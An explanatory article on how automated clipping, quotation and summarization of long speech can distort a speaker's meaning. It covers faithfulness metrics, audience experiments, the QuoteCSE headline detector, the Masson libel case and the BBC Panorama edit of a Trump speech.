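# Faithfulness of automated clips, quotations and summaries of long speech

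## How a long recording becomes a clip, a quotation or a summary

Speech summarization automatically shortens spoken material to its essential content. Research on it grew quickly around 2000, with work on telephone calls and broadcast news, and it is now used mainly for meetings, podcasts, lectures and online video. Related software cuts clips (short stretches of audio or video published on their own) and extracts quotations. Extractive output copies passages from the source, while abstractive output puts the content into new words. *Summarizing Speech*, a survey by Retkowski, Züfle and colleagues (2025), reports that abstractive methods now dominate in written summaries. Clips and quotations are extractive almost by definition, though not as purely as they appear to be.

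The large platforms have started to build in clipping tools. Google promised podcasters AI help with clips and Shorts, YouTube's short videos, in *Here’s what YouTube announced at Made on YouTube 2025* (2025). In November 2026, YouTube extended its clips tool to let creators turn segments of a podcast episode into vertical Shorts, as Southern reported in *YouTube's Clips Tool Turns Podcast Episodes Into Shorts* (2026).

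An invented passage makes it easier to see what can go wrong on the way. Suppose that a mayor, an hour into an interview about the local power plant, says:

> "People keep telling me we should close the plant tomorrow. I used to think so too. But until the new line runs, closing it would leave the town without power."

The mayor reports a view that other people hold, admits to having shared it, and then gives a reason against it that applies only until the new line starts running.

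### From recording to extract

Most systems first use speech recognition to turn the audio into a transcript, then work only from that text. The transcript leaves out most of the tone, pauses and emphasis, and any wrongly transcribed word carries over into the later steps.

Studies differ on how much misheard words affect a summary. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of contests in transcribing far-microphone conversation, reports that language models summarized the transcripts of better and worse systems nearly equally well. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), which covers English conversations in healthcare and elsewhere, reports that summaries of machine transcripts scored 2 to 5 points lower on average than summaries of human ones. A third result may explain both. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, ran foreign-language telephone calls through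 speech recognition and machine translation before summarizing them. The summaries became vaguer. The share of important facts they included fell by nearly half, yet more than 90% of what they contained was still supported by the conversation. Translation errors account for part of that drop, but the pattern suggests that a bad transcript tends to produce a vague summary more than a false one, and that a fluent summary is poor evidence of a good transcript.

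Diarization, the automatic labelling of who spoke when, runs before, after or together with speech recognition. Its usual measure, the diarization error rate, is the total time in which the software misses speech, detects speech where there is none, or picks the wrong speaker, divided by the total speaking time. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages. The best had an error rate of 11.2% overall and 6.6% on English. Missed speech was the largest cause of error, mostly in segments of about 350 milliseconds at the edges of a speaker's turn. A system that diarizes before it transcribes can lose the speech in these segments, which is roughly one word each at an ordinary talking pace.

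A missing word leaves a gap, but a wrong speaker label can attribute a commitment to the wrong person, as Vispute, Mishra and Saxena point out in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026). For example, if the software attributes the mayor's "I used to think so too" to the interviewer, the interviewer appears to be the one who changed their mind. Crosstalk makes this problem worse. People talk over each other in about 30% of the speech in the office meetings they used, and several of the commercial services they tested assign each word to only one speaker, with no record of who else was talking. A system can also transcribe words accurately and still label speakers poorly. In *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a comparison on online Spanish classes, the system with the fewest transcription errors had the highest diarization error, 19.1% against 10.7% for the best system.

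Speech has no paragraphs, so the software next divides the transcript into segments. Some programs divide it into chapters where the topic changes. Others, such as *Clips2Story* (Wang, Xu and Dong, 2026), which builds short videos around a keyword, cut where the picture changes. In its collection of news videos, the average shot lasts 8.4 seconds and people talk at about 188 words a minute. The mayor's thirty words would take 9.6 seconds at that rate, so a cut could easily fall between the old view and the reason for dropping it. Merging neighbouring shots into scenes raised the average to 33 seconds, which would usually be long enough to keep the two together.

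The next step is selection. The program of Wang and colleagues converts the keyword, and each segment's transcript and image caption, into lists of numbers that represent meaning. It ranks the segments by their similarity to the keyword and passes up to fifteen minutes of the top-ranked material to a language model, which picks and orders the final clips. A search for "plant closure" should easily find the mayor's first sentence. The sentence that changes its meaning, "I used to think so too," contains no word about plants or closing and would probably rank low if it were in a segment of its own.

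Barua, Benharrak and colleagues (2025) interviewed five professional editors for *Lotus*. The editors typically set a goal for the short video, watch the long one with that goal in mind and collect the best moments. One of them wanted a compelling hook, an opening that catches the viewer, within the first three seconds. The best hook in the mayor's remarks, by far, is "we should close the plant tomorrow". Commercial software is built with similar aims. OpusClip advertises "viral clips", so expected engagement (views, shares and the like) affects which moments it selects.

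After selecting passages, the software trims, joins or rewords them. A splice joins two passages that were apart in the recording. The software can also change the order of passages. Wang and colleagues shuffled the segments before giving them to the language model, to imitate an unsorted archive, then compared the order of the result with the original on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The version that uses only original footage scored 0.56, and the version that adds bridging narration scored 0.27.

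Rewording can also change the speech that viewers hear. In Barua and colleagues' system, a language model writes a shortened script, a synthetic voice reads it, and the software adds matching footage. The editor can choose the voice of one of the video's own narrators, in which case viewers would hear that voice speaking sentences the narrator never said.

The last step is to add captions and a title, which are both small summaries. Software often shortens captions to fit the screen, and Retkowski and colleagues describe chapter titles as extreme summaries. Even a clip that copies the recording exactly can therefore appear under a newly written title, such as "Mayor: close the plant". Barua and colleagues compared twenty short videos with their long originals and found that eighteen had a link to the full version in the description, though a link helps only the viewers who follow it.

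### Four extracts from the plant passage

Ordinary operations from this pipeline are enough to produce four misleading extracts from the invented passage.

- A clip that starts four words late and so drops the reporting phrase: "We should close the plant tomorrow."
- A quotation that keeps the abandoned view and stops before the present one: "People keep telling me we should close the plant tomorrow. I used to think so too."
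- A splice that removes eight words from the middle: "We should close the plant until the new line runs."
- A summary that overstates: "The mayor opposes closing the plant, because closure would leave the town without power."

The splice changes the meaning most drastically. The mayor wants the plant open until the new line runs, but in the spliced version the mayor wants it closed for exactly that period, even though every word is genuine and in its original order. The error in the summary is less obvious. It omits the condition, so a temporary objection becomes a permanent one. Researchers call a quotation contextomized when taking it out of context changes the meaning the speaker intended.

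### Faithfulness and truth

An extract or summary is faithful if it conveys what the speaker conveyed, whether or not the speaker was right. Suppose the mayor has forgotten that the town has a backup supply. A faithful summary still reports the warning about lost power, and silently correcting the mistake would make it unfaithful, even if the correction is useful.

Usage in the field is looser than this. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which combines being true with matching the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separate the two in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They give the example of a machine summary that dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but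 not mentioned in the article. They were willing to accept true additions of this kind. That seems reasonable for a news digest, but it is much harder to defend for a record of what one person said, since readers will credit the addition to the speaker.

The same paper introduced the distinction, still used in the field, between intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material in the source, and extrinsic errors, which add material that is not there. Human annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles and found at least one of the two kinds in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of the errors were additions. The systems that wrote those summaries are obsolete, but additions are still the more common kind. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), they make up 95% of the faithfulness errors in language models' summaries of books.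 The errors in the extracts about the plant are all of the rarer, intrinsic kind. The extracts contain only what the mayor said, so a search for invented content would not flag any of them.

A summary can also omit the speaker and so present a claim as fact, as when a mayor's assertion becomes "Closing the plant would leave the town without power." Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8% of 192 machine summaries of typed chats. They consider it tolerable when little is at stake but a real error in, for example, a bank's record of a customer's call.

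### Three levels of checking

Wording accuracy means that the quoted words match the speaker's. Support, or entailment, means that a claim follows from the full source. Impression is what people who encounter only the extract conclude the speaker believes.

The late-starting clip is accurate in its wording, since the mayor did say those six words in that order, but the full passage does not support the claim that the mayor wants the plant closed tomorrow.

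The quotation does better. Its wording is exact and everything in it follows from the source, since people do keep saying this to the mayor and the mayor did once agree. But it can still mislead. A careful reader will notice "used to" and have to guess the mayor's present view. Some will infer lingering sympathy for closure and others flat opposition, and neither is the mayor's position. Comparing the texts cannot show how many readers would go wrong, which is an empirical question.

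Failure at one level does not imply failure at the next, either. If "Until the new line is up, shutting the plant would black out the town" is presented as a quotation, the wording is wrong, but the claim is fully supported and readers get the right idea. The overstated summary quotes nothing, so the first test that applies to it is support, which it fails.

### What automatic scores can reach

ROUGE, the most common score in summarization research, counts the words and word sequences that a machine summary shares with a reference summary, normally one written by a person. Suppose the reference is "The speaker says we should not close the plant until the new line runs" and the machine summary is the same sentence without "not". The machine summary contains 13 of the reference's 14 words and 11 of its 13 adjacent word pairs, so it scores very high despite meaning the opposite. If the reference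 is the transcript, word overlap can give a rough check of wording accuracy, but it does not measure whether the transcript supports the summary's claims. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment measures tracked human judgments of faithfulness better.

An entailment checker is a model that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a summary, the software splits the text into single claims and tests each one to see whether the transcript supports it. The checker that Sung and colleagues used compares each claim with five lines of conversation at a time and accepts it if any five lines score above a threshold. They tried it on telephone conversations for which people had already written supported and unsupported statements. At the threshold they chose, it accepted 92% of the supported statements but rejected only 40% of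 the unsupported ones. A stricter setting rejected 61% of the unsupported statements but accepted only 85% of the supported ones. Most of the wrongly accepted statements had a swapped tense or speaker. In one case, a woman recalled her mother getting in trouble *if* someone was sick, and the checker accepted the statement that the mother had got in trouble for being sick. The plant passage also depends on who holds the view, when, and under what condition.

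An LLM judge is a language model that receives a source, an output and a scoring guide, and grades the output. It too works mainly at the level of support. Malin and colleagues conclude that such judges usually agree with human raters better than other automatic measures do, but their accuracy varies by type of error. Ramnath and colleagues asked four models to find specific errors in their chat summaries, using a measure on which guessing earns 50%. GPT-5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73% on swapped speakers, but they scored 55% and 52% on changed meaning, a category that includes exaggeration and questions turned into statements. The human annotators had marked that category rather strictly, and newer models may well do better, but the overstated summary falls into this category.

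Of the three, only an LLM judge can answer a question about the impression an extract gives. A researcher can show it the extract alone and ask what the speaker believes, but the answer is a prediction of what an audience would think. Measuring the impression itself requires showing the extract to people who have not heard the recording and asking them the same question.

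## Quotations that change a speaker's meaning: audience experiments and a headline detector

Most accounts credit the word contextomy, for quoting out of context, to the American journalist Milton Mayer, but this origin is hard to confirm. He supposedly coined it to describe how Julius Streicher's Nazi weekly *Der Stürmer* printed truncated passages from the Talmud that seemed to recommend greed and murder. Fallacy Files' *In the Mailbox* (2011), a page on a website about errors of reasoning, traces the word to a 1989 book on misquotation by Paul Boller and John George, who say only that Mayer once used it. A search by the site did not find where he used it.

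Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher now at the University of Texas at Austin, published two articles on contextomy in 2005. He uses the word in the broad sense given earlier, which includes excerpts in which every word is genuine.

*Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) describes how a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore during the 1996 US presidential campaign as saying "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had spoken those words in a television interview four years earlier, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim with a straight face, and he went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer. The aide cut the attribution, just as the late-starting clip of the mayor drops "People keep telling me".

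The missing context can also be that the speaker was joking. In 1989 Representative Claudine Schneider told a Republican gathering that Vice-President Dan Quayle regretted not having studied Latin harder before a tour of Latin America. She then admitted that the story was a joke, but several publications reported it as fact.

Quotation marks make such errors worse because readers take them as a sign of exact copying. Several researchers cited in *Quote … Unquote* (2006) argue that a direct quotation also suggests that it preserves the speaker's intentions. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* points out that the shorter a passage is, the more its meaning depends on what surrounded it. Clips that last a few seconds are therefore more likely to mislead.

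### What audiences conclude, and whether context repairs it

McGlone's article *Quoted Out of Context: Contextomy and Its Consequences*, in the *Journal of Communication*, examines how quotations taken out of context affect audiences. Such a quotation can give people a false impression of the speaker, and some of that impression can linger even after they see the words in context.

This fits a larger body of research on corrections. In a typical experiment, participants read a story about an event, then a correction of one detail, and then answer questions that require inference. Corrections consistently weaken the influence of the wrong detail without removing it. Reading the original passage may well help less than reading an explicit correction, because readers have to notice for themselves that the quotation misled them. Most of the short videos that Barua and colleagues examined linked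 to the full recording. If McGlone's result holds for video, such a link would not fully undo a bad clip, even for viewers who follow it.

It is unclear how far to trust the result. McGlone's current publication list (2026) includes later book chapters on selective quotation (2009) and on lying and quotation (2019), but no further journal article with quotation in its title. His recent experiments mostly concern health and emergency messages. The lingering effect is plausible, given the research on corrections, but its size for a spoken clip is unknown.

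Some newer work does use edited video, but to train and test detectors. *FMNV* (Wang, Qian and Li, 2025), a collection of misleading news videos, includes a class called cherry-picked editing, in which someone removes a speaker's moderate remarks or leaves out the peaceful scenes. For *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), editors recut real videos to mislead, by selecting, reordering or splicing footage. To check whether a recut worked, a model describes the edited video from its pictures and subtitles, without the sound, and a second prompt is used to compare that description with what the editor wanted viewers to take away. Because a model stands in for the audience, the check can show only that an edit misleads a model, which is some reason to expect that it would mislead people.

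### Measuring the gap between two audiences

The simplest experiment with people gives one group only the extract and another the full source. Both groups report what they think the speaker believes, and the gap between their average answers measures the distortion.

*Toxicity Detection* (2020) used this design to test whether context changes how offensive a written comment seems. Annotators rated 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw each comment with the discussion title and the comment it replied to, and the other group saw only the comment itself. No annotator was in both groups, because a person who has seen the context cannot then judge the comment as if they had not. Context made nine comments seem more toxic and four seem less toxic.

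In an average over all 250 comments, the four would partly cancel the nine, so a researcher studying clips should calculate the gap for each extract separately. Context changed the verdict on only about one comment in twenty, but the comments were a random sample. An editor choosing clips, or a program that imitates one, picks the most striking lines, which may depend on context much more often.

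As a worked example using the plant passage, suppose a researcher randomly assigns 500 people to five groups of 100. One group hears the mayor's whole interview, and each of the others gets one of the four extracts. Everyone then rates two statements from 0 (the mayor certainly disagrees) to 100 (the mayor certainly agrees). The averages below are invented, and the figures in brackets show the difference from the average for the group that heard the whole interview.

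| What the group met | "Close the plant now" | "Close it once the new line runs" |
|---|---|---|
| Full interview | 10 | 65 |
| Late-starting clip | 90 (+80) | 85 (+20) |
| Quotation of the abandoned view | 35 (+25) | 50 (−15) |
| Splice | 90 (+80) | 20 (−45) |
| Overstated summary | 5 (−5) | 15 (−50) |

The summary looks harmless on the first statement alone. If individual answers typically vary by about 25 points around their group's average, the margin of error on each gap is about 7 points, so a gap of −5 could easily be chance. The distortion appears only in the second column, because the summary left out the condition.

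Averages can also hide a distortion. The quotation of the abandoned view leaves people unsure of the speaker's meaning. If five-sixths of the group given that quotation had answered 0 on the first statement and the rest 60, the average would be 10, the same as in the full-interview group, even though one person in six had badly misunderstood. The spread of the answers is therefore worth comparing as well as the averages.

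Researchers could test McGlone's lingering effect by giving a sixth group the late-starting clip first and then the full interview. If that group averaged 30 on closing the plant now, a quarter of the 80-point gap would have remained despite the original context.

Random assignment is essential because people who choose to watch a mayor for an hour probably know more about local politics, and like the mayor more, than people who watch a clip in passing. Without random assignment, the gap between the two audiences would reflect these differences as well as the effect of the clip.

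The researcher should also fix the questions before collecting any answers, because almost any extract can look distorted if there are enough questions to choose from. A question's wording can also reveal what the clip left out. The second statement in the table, for example, tells the clip's audience that a new line is coming, which the clip did not. It is safer to ask an open question first, such as "What does the mayor think should happen to the plant?", and to have coders grade the replies without knowing which version each person was given.

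The full-source group is only a proxy for the speaker's view, because people who hear the whole source can misunderstand it too. In a 1999 interview, Gore said that he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", which opponents turned into a claim to have invented it. Walton and Macagno consider the phrase clumsy and read it as a claim to have promoted the Internet in Congress. But many people who watched the whole interview may have heard the same boast that the opponents did. The measured gap between the two groups would then be zero, even though Gore could still fairly complain that he had been misrepresented.

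So the researcher needs a separate written account of what the speaker said and meant. Asking the speaker helps, but speakers have an interest in the answer. When a newspaper quoted Barack Obama as telling Democrats in Congress that he had become a symbol of America's best traditions, his campaign replied with a longer and humbler version of the remark. Walton and Macagno's notion of commitment offers a better standard. A speaker's commitments are the claims that others can fairly hold the speaker to, given what was said. The mayor is committed to keeping the plant open until the new line runs, whatever the mayor privately thinks. Two people who have read the whole transcript could write down these commitments before anyone cuts a clip.

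Most of the cost is paying people to listen. At $15 an hour, paying 100 people to hear an hour-long interview costs $1,500, while paying 100 people to spend two minutes on a clip costs $50. Clips from the same interview can share the full-interview group, so testing ten of them would cost $2,000, or $200 each. A researcher who cares only about gaps of 20 points or more could use about 25 people per group, at a quarter of the price. Playing only the few minutes around the clip would be cheaper still, but it would miss a qualification that came half an hour later. Even at $50 a clip, the method is suited to checking a sample of a service's output and occasional high-stakes clips, not to screening everything.

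### QuoteCSE, a detector for Korean headlines

Screening every quotation requires software. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for headline quotes that change the speaker's meaning. The longer quotation usually appears in the article below the headline. The detector was built for written Korean news published by human editors. For a clip or quotation from a podcast, the transcript would take the article's place.

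The main example is a headline that quoted a financial expert as saying that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon. In the article, the expert said the country might end up like Greece if it did not maintain its fiscal health. The headline left out the condition, much as the summary of the mayor's remarks did. The other label, "modified", is for headline quotes that change the wording but keep the meaning. For example, one article quoted a long sentence about avoiding unnecessary gatherings, appointments and outings, which its headline shortened to "Avoid unnecessary gatherings altogether".

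Two journalism undergraduates labelled the headline quotes, using guidelines from a professor of mass communication. After eight practice rounds over two weeks, their agreement on 200 articles reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team started from a random sample of 2,000 articles and excluded those that contained the headline quote word for word, since a text search can find these. That left 814 contextomized and 786 modified quotes.

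The detector, QuoteCSE, represents each quote as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Contrastive learning adjusts the embeddings so that texts that belong together end up close and other texts end up far apart. The team decided which texts belong together using the journalistic rule that a quote in a headline should have a counterpart in the article. For each headline quote, the software takes the most similar quote in the article as the match. It also picks another quote from the article at random as a "hard negative", which is hard to tell apart from the match because both concern the same topic. It discards articles in which even the best match is not very similar, since their headlines may be contextomized. This process requires no human labels, so the team could train on 69,020 articles.

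Training works through 16 articles at a time and tries to reduce a penalty. For headline quote *i* the penalty is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding of the headline quote, $h_i^+$ that of its match and $h_i^-$ that of its hard negative. The function sim measures how close two embeddings are, $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in closeness affect the fraction, and $N$ is 16. The fraction is the match's share of a total over 32 quotes: the match, the hard negative, and 30 quotes from the other 15 articles. If all 32 are equally close to the headline quote, the fraction is 1/32 and the penalty is about 3.5. As training pulls the match closer and pushes the other 31 away, the fraction rises towards 1 and the penalty falls towards 0.

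The team used the human labels only after this, to train a small classifier that tells contextomized headline quotes from modified ones. The classifier receives the embeddings of the headline quote and of the article quote closest to it. The team trained it on 80% of the labelled articles, tested it on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over 15 random splits.

| Detector | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
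| SBERT, a sentence-embedding model | 0.44 | 0.591 |
| SimCSE, trained on inference examples | 0.617 | 0.623 |
| BERT, a general language model from 2018 | 0.665 | 0.662 |
| SimCSE, trained on headline quotes | 0.69 | 0.686 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the labelled articles | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| QuoteCSE | 0.77 | 0.768 |

F1 combines the share of flagged quotes that are contextomized with the share of contextomized quotes that the detector flags. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random contextomized quote above a random modified one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. SimCSE is an older contrastive method that pairs each text with a slightly altered copy.

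About half of the labelled quotes are contextomized, so a rule that flags every quote would reach an F1 of about 0.67 on that class, higher than three of the baselines. QuoteCSE beats the fine-tuned BERT by only 0.016, which is less than two standard errors.

The better evidence for the method comes from tests that removed or replaced parts of it. F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.674 without the hard negatives, and to 0.70 when SimCSE's disturbed copies replaced the matching quotes. Learning to separate a quote from others on the same topic apparently contributed most to the score.

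The typical false alarm was a headline that condensed several quotes into one. For example, one headline read "Prison-like conditions... Poor food". The article quoted someone as saying that living in Sapporo felt like being in prison and, separately, that the food was poor. QuoteCSE compares the headline with one quote at a time, so it found no good match and flagged a fair summary.

### What a matching test must miss

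Song and colleagues count a quote as contextomized only if no quote in the article matches it in meaning. McGlone's definition doesn't require this. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Contextomies*, a collection of well-known cases, instead includes only accurate quotes that give a false impression without their context.

An article that printed Gore's full sentence would contain the aide's quotation word for word, so Song and colleagues would have excluded the case before labelling. Two of the extracts from the plant passage, the late-starting clip and the quotation of the abandoned view, would be missed for the same reason. A matching test passes any exact excerpt, even if the speaker was reporting someone else's view, recalling an old one or joking, or stated a condition in the next sentence. Better embeddings would not help, because the words already match exactly.

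The splice is different because "We should close the plant until the new line runs" appears nowhere in the mayor's remarks, so a matching test might catch it. But Song and colleagues suggest that future detectors consider several quotes at once, to avoid false alarms like the one about Sapporo. That could let the splice through, because "We should close the plant" and "until the new line runs" are both in the transcript. A detector that matched the pieces separately would also have to check that joining them had not changed their meaning.

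Comparing a headline with its article also fails to catch a misleading quote if the reporter cut the interview that way in the article, because the two match. Software that has the transcript of the whole recording avoids this problem if it compares the extract with that transcript rather than with an earlier extract.

### Later detectors

Like other models of its generation, QuoteCSE is small and processes a few sentences at a time. Later detectors process more of the source, and some are designed to identify what an extract leaves out.

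The models in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) rate a statement's importance from the text around it, as a step towards detecting reports that omit important statements. The best model reached an F1 of 0.887 with 500 words of context. The task and data differ from QuoteCSE's, so this score doesn't show that the model would beat QuoteCSE on headlines, but the approach suits clips better. The late-starting clip is faulty because it omits the mayor's warning about lost power, which is surely important. At the pace of the news videos mentioned earlier, 500 words is less than three minutes of talk, but current language models can process the transcript of a whole interview at once.

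Researchers have also studied automated detection of quotation errors in scholarly writing, where a citing author misreports what a cited work says, usually in their own words. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models material from the full text of the cited work, compared three ways of including it, and found that further training on the task improved detection.

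A model with access to the source can still misjudge a distortion. In one case from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a citing passage had changed "machine learning" to "device learning", a distortion that the annotators' guidelines specifically cover. The model under test detected the substitution but labelled it a minor typo and marked the citation as correct. A more thorough comparison of the two texts would not have helped, because the model had already found the difference.

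## Altered quotes and spliced speeches: the Masson case and the Panorama edit

Courts also have to decide whether a difference between a quotation and its source matters. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court compared printed quotations with long taped interviews and set a standard for altered quotations in American libel law.

The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until its board dismissed him, soon after a 1981 lecture that he ended by calling psychoanalysis sterile. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him, and *The New Yorker* published her two-part article in December 1983. Masson sued for libel. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, he was objecting to six quotations, none of which appears in the same form in the more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm said that some conversations had not been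 recorded, and that she had typed up her notes of these and thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes.

| Printed version | Closest words on tape | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior analysts treated him "like an intellectual gigolo" | They saw him as "a private asset but a public liability", too junior to be seen with | Yes |
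| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; earlier in the interview, he and a colleague planned great parties and would "pass women on to each other" | Yes, but a closer question |
| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his family's roots | No |
| He did not know why he had put the remark about sterility in his lecture | He put it in because "it was true" | Yes |
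| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | No other analyst shared his position, and "analysis stands or falls with me now" | Yes |
| Asked to keep silent about his dismissal because it was "the honorable thing to do", he was "the wrong man" | He was "the wrong man" for a longer plea, which also offered to save his face and perhaps bring him back | Yes |

The last column gives only what a jury could find, because the lower courts had ruled for Malcolm without a trial. The Supreme Court therefore had to assume that Masson was telling the truth wherever the tapes did not contradict him.

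The "wrong man" passage is the closest of the six to a modern clip. Masson accused Malcolm of inventing the other five, but here he complained of an omission. She left out the part of the plea that offered him something in return for silence. As a result, his closing line, which turns down a deal on the tape, seems in print to admit that he is not a man to do the honorable thing.

### Why the Court chose meaning over wording

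Masson argued that any knowing change to a quotation, beyond correcting grammar or syntax, should count as a falsehood. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this rule, partly because of how journalists work. A reporter with only notes has to reconstruct sentences, and even one with a tape has to add punctuation and make rambling speech readable. If a speaker uses the wrong name by accident, a reporter may change it to preserve the meaning. The justices also thought the only way to distinguish tidying from real alteration was to ask what the words convey to a reasonable reader. Finally, libel law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputation, and a change that preserves the meaning does not cause that damage.

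So the Court held that a deliberate alteration amounts to a knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". It drew on an older test from libel law, under which a statement is false if it "would have a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the truth. An audience experiment with two groups measures very nearly the same thing.

The Court also rejected the appeals court's looser rule, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Authors have that freedom when they describe an ambiguous source in their own words, but readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's statement, not the author's interpretation of it.

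The freedom to interpret can excuse a serious distortion. In a 1971 case that the Court discussed and left standing, *Time* magazine had quoted an official report's account of police brutality without mentioning that the report was repeating allegations from a civil complaint. *Time* won because it was unclear whether the report endorsed the allegations. But the omission turns an allegation into a finding, and it is the same kind of omission as dropping "People keep telling me" from the mayor's remarks.

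The chosen rule is more or less strict depending on what the reader wants to know. The Court thought the printed quote "it sounded better" was harmless because Malcolm had conveyed the gist, that Masson took an abandoned family name as his middle name. But on tape he explained at length that his grandfather had dropped the name to hide his Jewishness. A reader interested in Masson's attitude to his background would learn something from the tape that the printed line leaves out, and might reasonably call the change material.

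Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, disagreed with the majority's rule. He argued that Malcolm's quotation marks asserted that Masson had spoken those words, so if she knew he had not, the quotation was already a knowing falsehood. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". White argued that a writer with a tape has no reason to be unsure of the words, and that any writer who is unsure can leave out the quotation marks.

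The ruling sent the case back to the lower courts, and two jury trials followed. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the second jury found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires.

### The Panorama edit

The BBC's edit of a speech by Donald Trump used only words he had spoken. On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast an hour-long documentary, *Trump: A Second Chance?* It included 12 seconds of his speech of 6 January 2021, given before some of his supporters stormed the Capitol. The clip began "We're going to walk down to the Capitol and I'll be there with you", then continued with "we fight like hell" and a warning that people who did not fight would lose their country.

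Trump's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) gives the position of each passage in the speech, which lasted almost 71 minutes.

| Time into speech | What Trump said | What the clip kept |
|---|---|---|
| 14:52 | He and the crowd would walk to the Capitol and "cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women", though some of them not so much | The walk and his promise to be there |
| 15:48 | The crowd would march "to peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard" | Nothing |
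| 69:30 | He had said that something was "really wrong", and "we fight like hell" | The fighting and the warning |

The two passages that *Panorama* used start 54 minutes and 38 seconds apart in Trump's speech. Trump spoke about fighting after claiming that something had gone wrong with the election, but the clip makes fighting seem to be what the crowd will do when it reaches the Capitol.

The clip also contains a less noticeable change. In the complaint's transcript, Trump says "I'll be there with you" before he mentions the Capitol, so the editors reversed those two phrases. Few people would call this change material, since he did promise to join a walk to the Capitol. Counting edits would not distinguish this harmless rearrangement from the splice in the same 12 seconds that changes what "fight" refers to.

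Even critics of the edit can get the order of the speech wrong. *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, by the law professor Jonathan Turley, places the "peacefully" line less than a minute after the "fight" line (Turley, 2026). By the times in the complaint, the "peacefully" line came nearly 54 minutes earlier. Trump was describing how the crowd would march when he said it, so it is weaker evidence of what he meant by "fight" than Turley's version suggests.

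Another BBC programme had joined these parts of the speech before *Panorama* did. According to Trump, a 2022 episode of *Newsnight* ran the line about cheering on senators straight into "we fight like hell". Mick Mulvaney, Trump's former acting chief of staff and a guest on the programme, objected on air that the fighting line came later.

The *Panorama* edit became a scandal in November 2025, when a newspaper published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser on the BBC's editorial standards. Prescott described an internal review that had found *Panorama* spliced two parts of the speech, and he concluded that this had "materially misled viewers". The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November. Four days later the BBC apologised. It accepted that the edit made separate excerpts look continuous and wrongly suggested that Trump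 had issued "a direct call for violent action". It called this unintentional and an error of judgment, promised not to show the programme again in that form, and refused to pay damages.

### Did the edit change the meaning?

Trump sued in Florida in December 2025, asking for $5 billion for defamation and another $5 billion for deceptive trade practices. He argues in his complaint that he never spoke this sequence of words, that the splice created a call for violence, and that omitting "peacefully and patriotically" made it worse. Turley agrees that the BBC "effectively created a new statement".

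The BBC's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss with Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) points out that Trump doesn't deny having spoken the words, but it contains no section arguing that the edit was accurate. It quotes the BBC's chair, who told Parliament that the edit was meant to convey the message of the speech and help viewers understand how Trump's supporters had received it. As evidence of this reception, the BBC cites more than 100 people charged over the riot who told courts that they had taken Trump's remarks as a call to action. One of them remembered Trump telling the crowd that everyone would march on Capitol Hill "to fight for our country", which is close to the spliced version.

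This argument is stronger than it may look, because if people who heard all 71 minutes came away with the same belief as people who saw 12 seconds, the two audiences would differ little. But these defendants are a poor sample of the speech's audience. The government had charged all of them over the riot, and many were asking for bail or a lighter sentence, which gave them a reason to blame the president. The programme could also have had a narrator or a supporter describe how supporters understood the speech. Instead, the splice presented their interpretation as Trump's own words, which is what the Supreme Court refused to allow for quotations in print.

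On the transcript alone, the edit fails the test of material change, and the BBC came close to conceding this in its correction. Most of its defence addresses other matters. The BBC argues that it never showed the programme in the United States, that the 45-minute international version did not contain the edit, and that Trump suffered no harm, since he won the election a week later and carried Florida by 13 points. It also argues that when true words are arranged to give a false impression, Trump has to show that the publisher intended the false meaning, or knew of it and was reckless about it.

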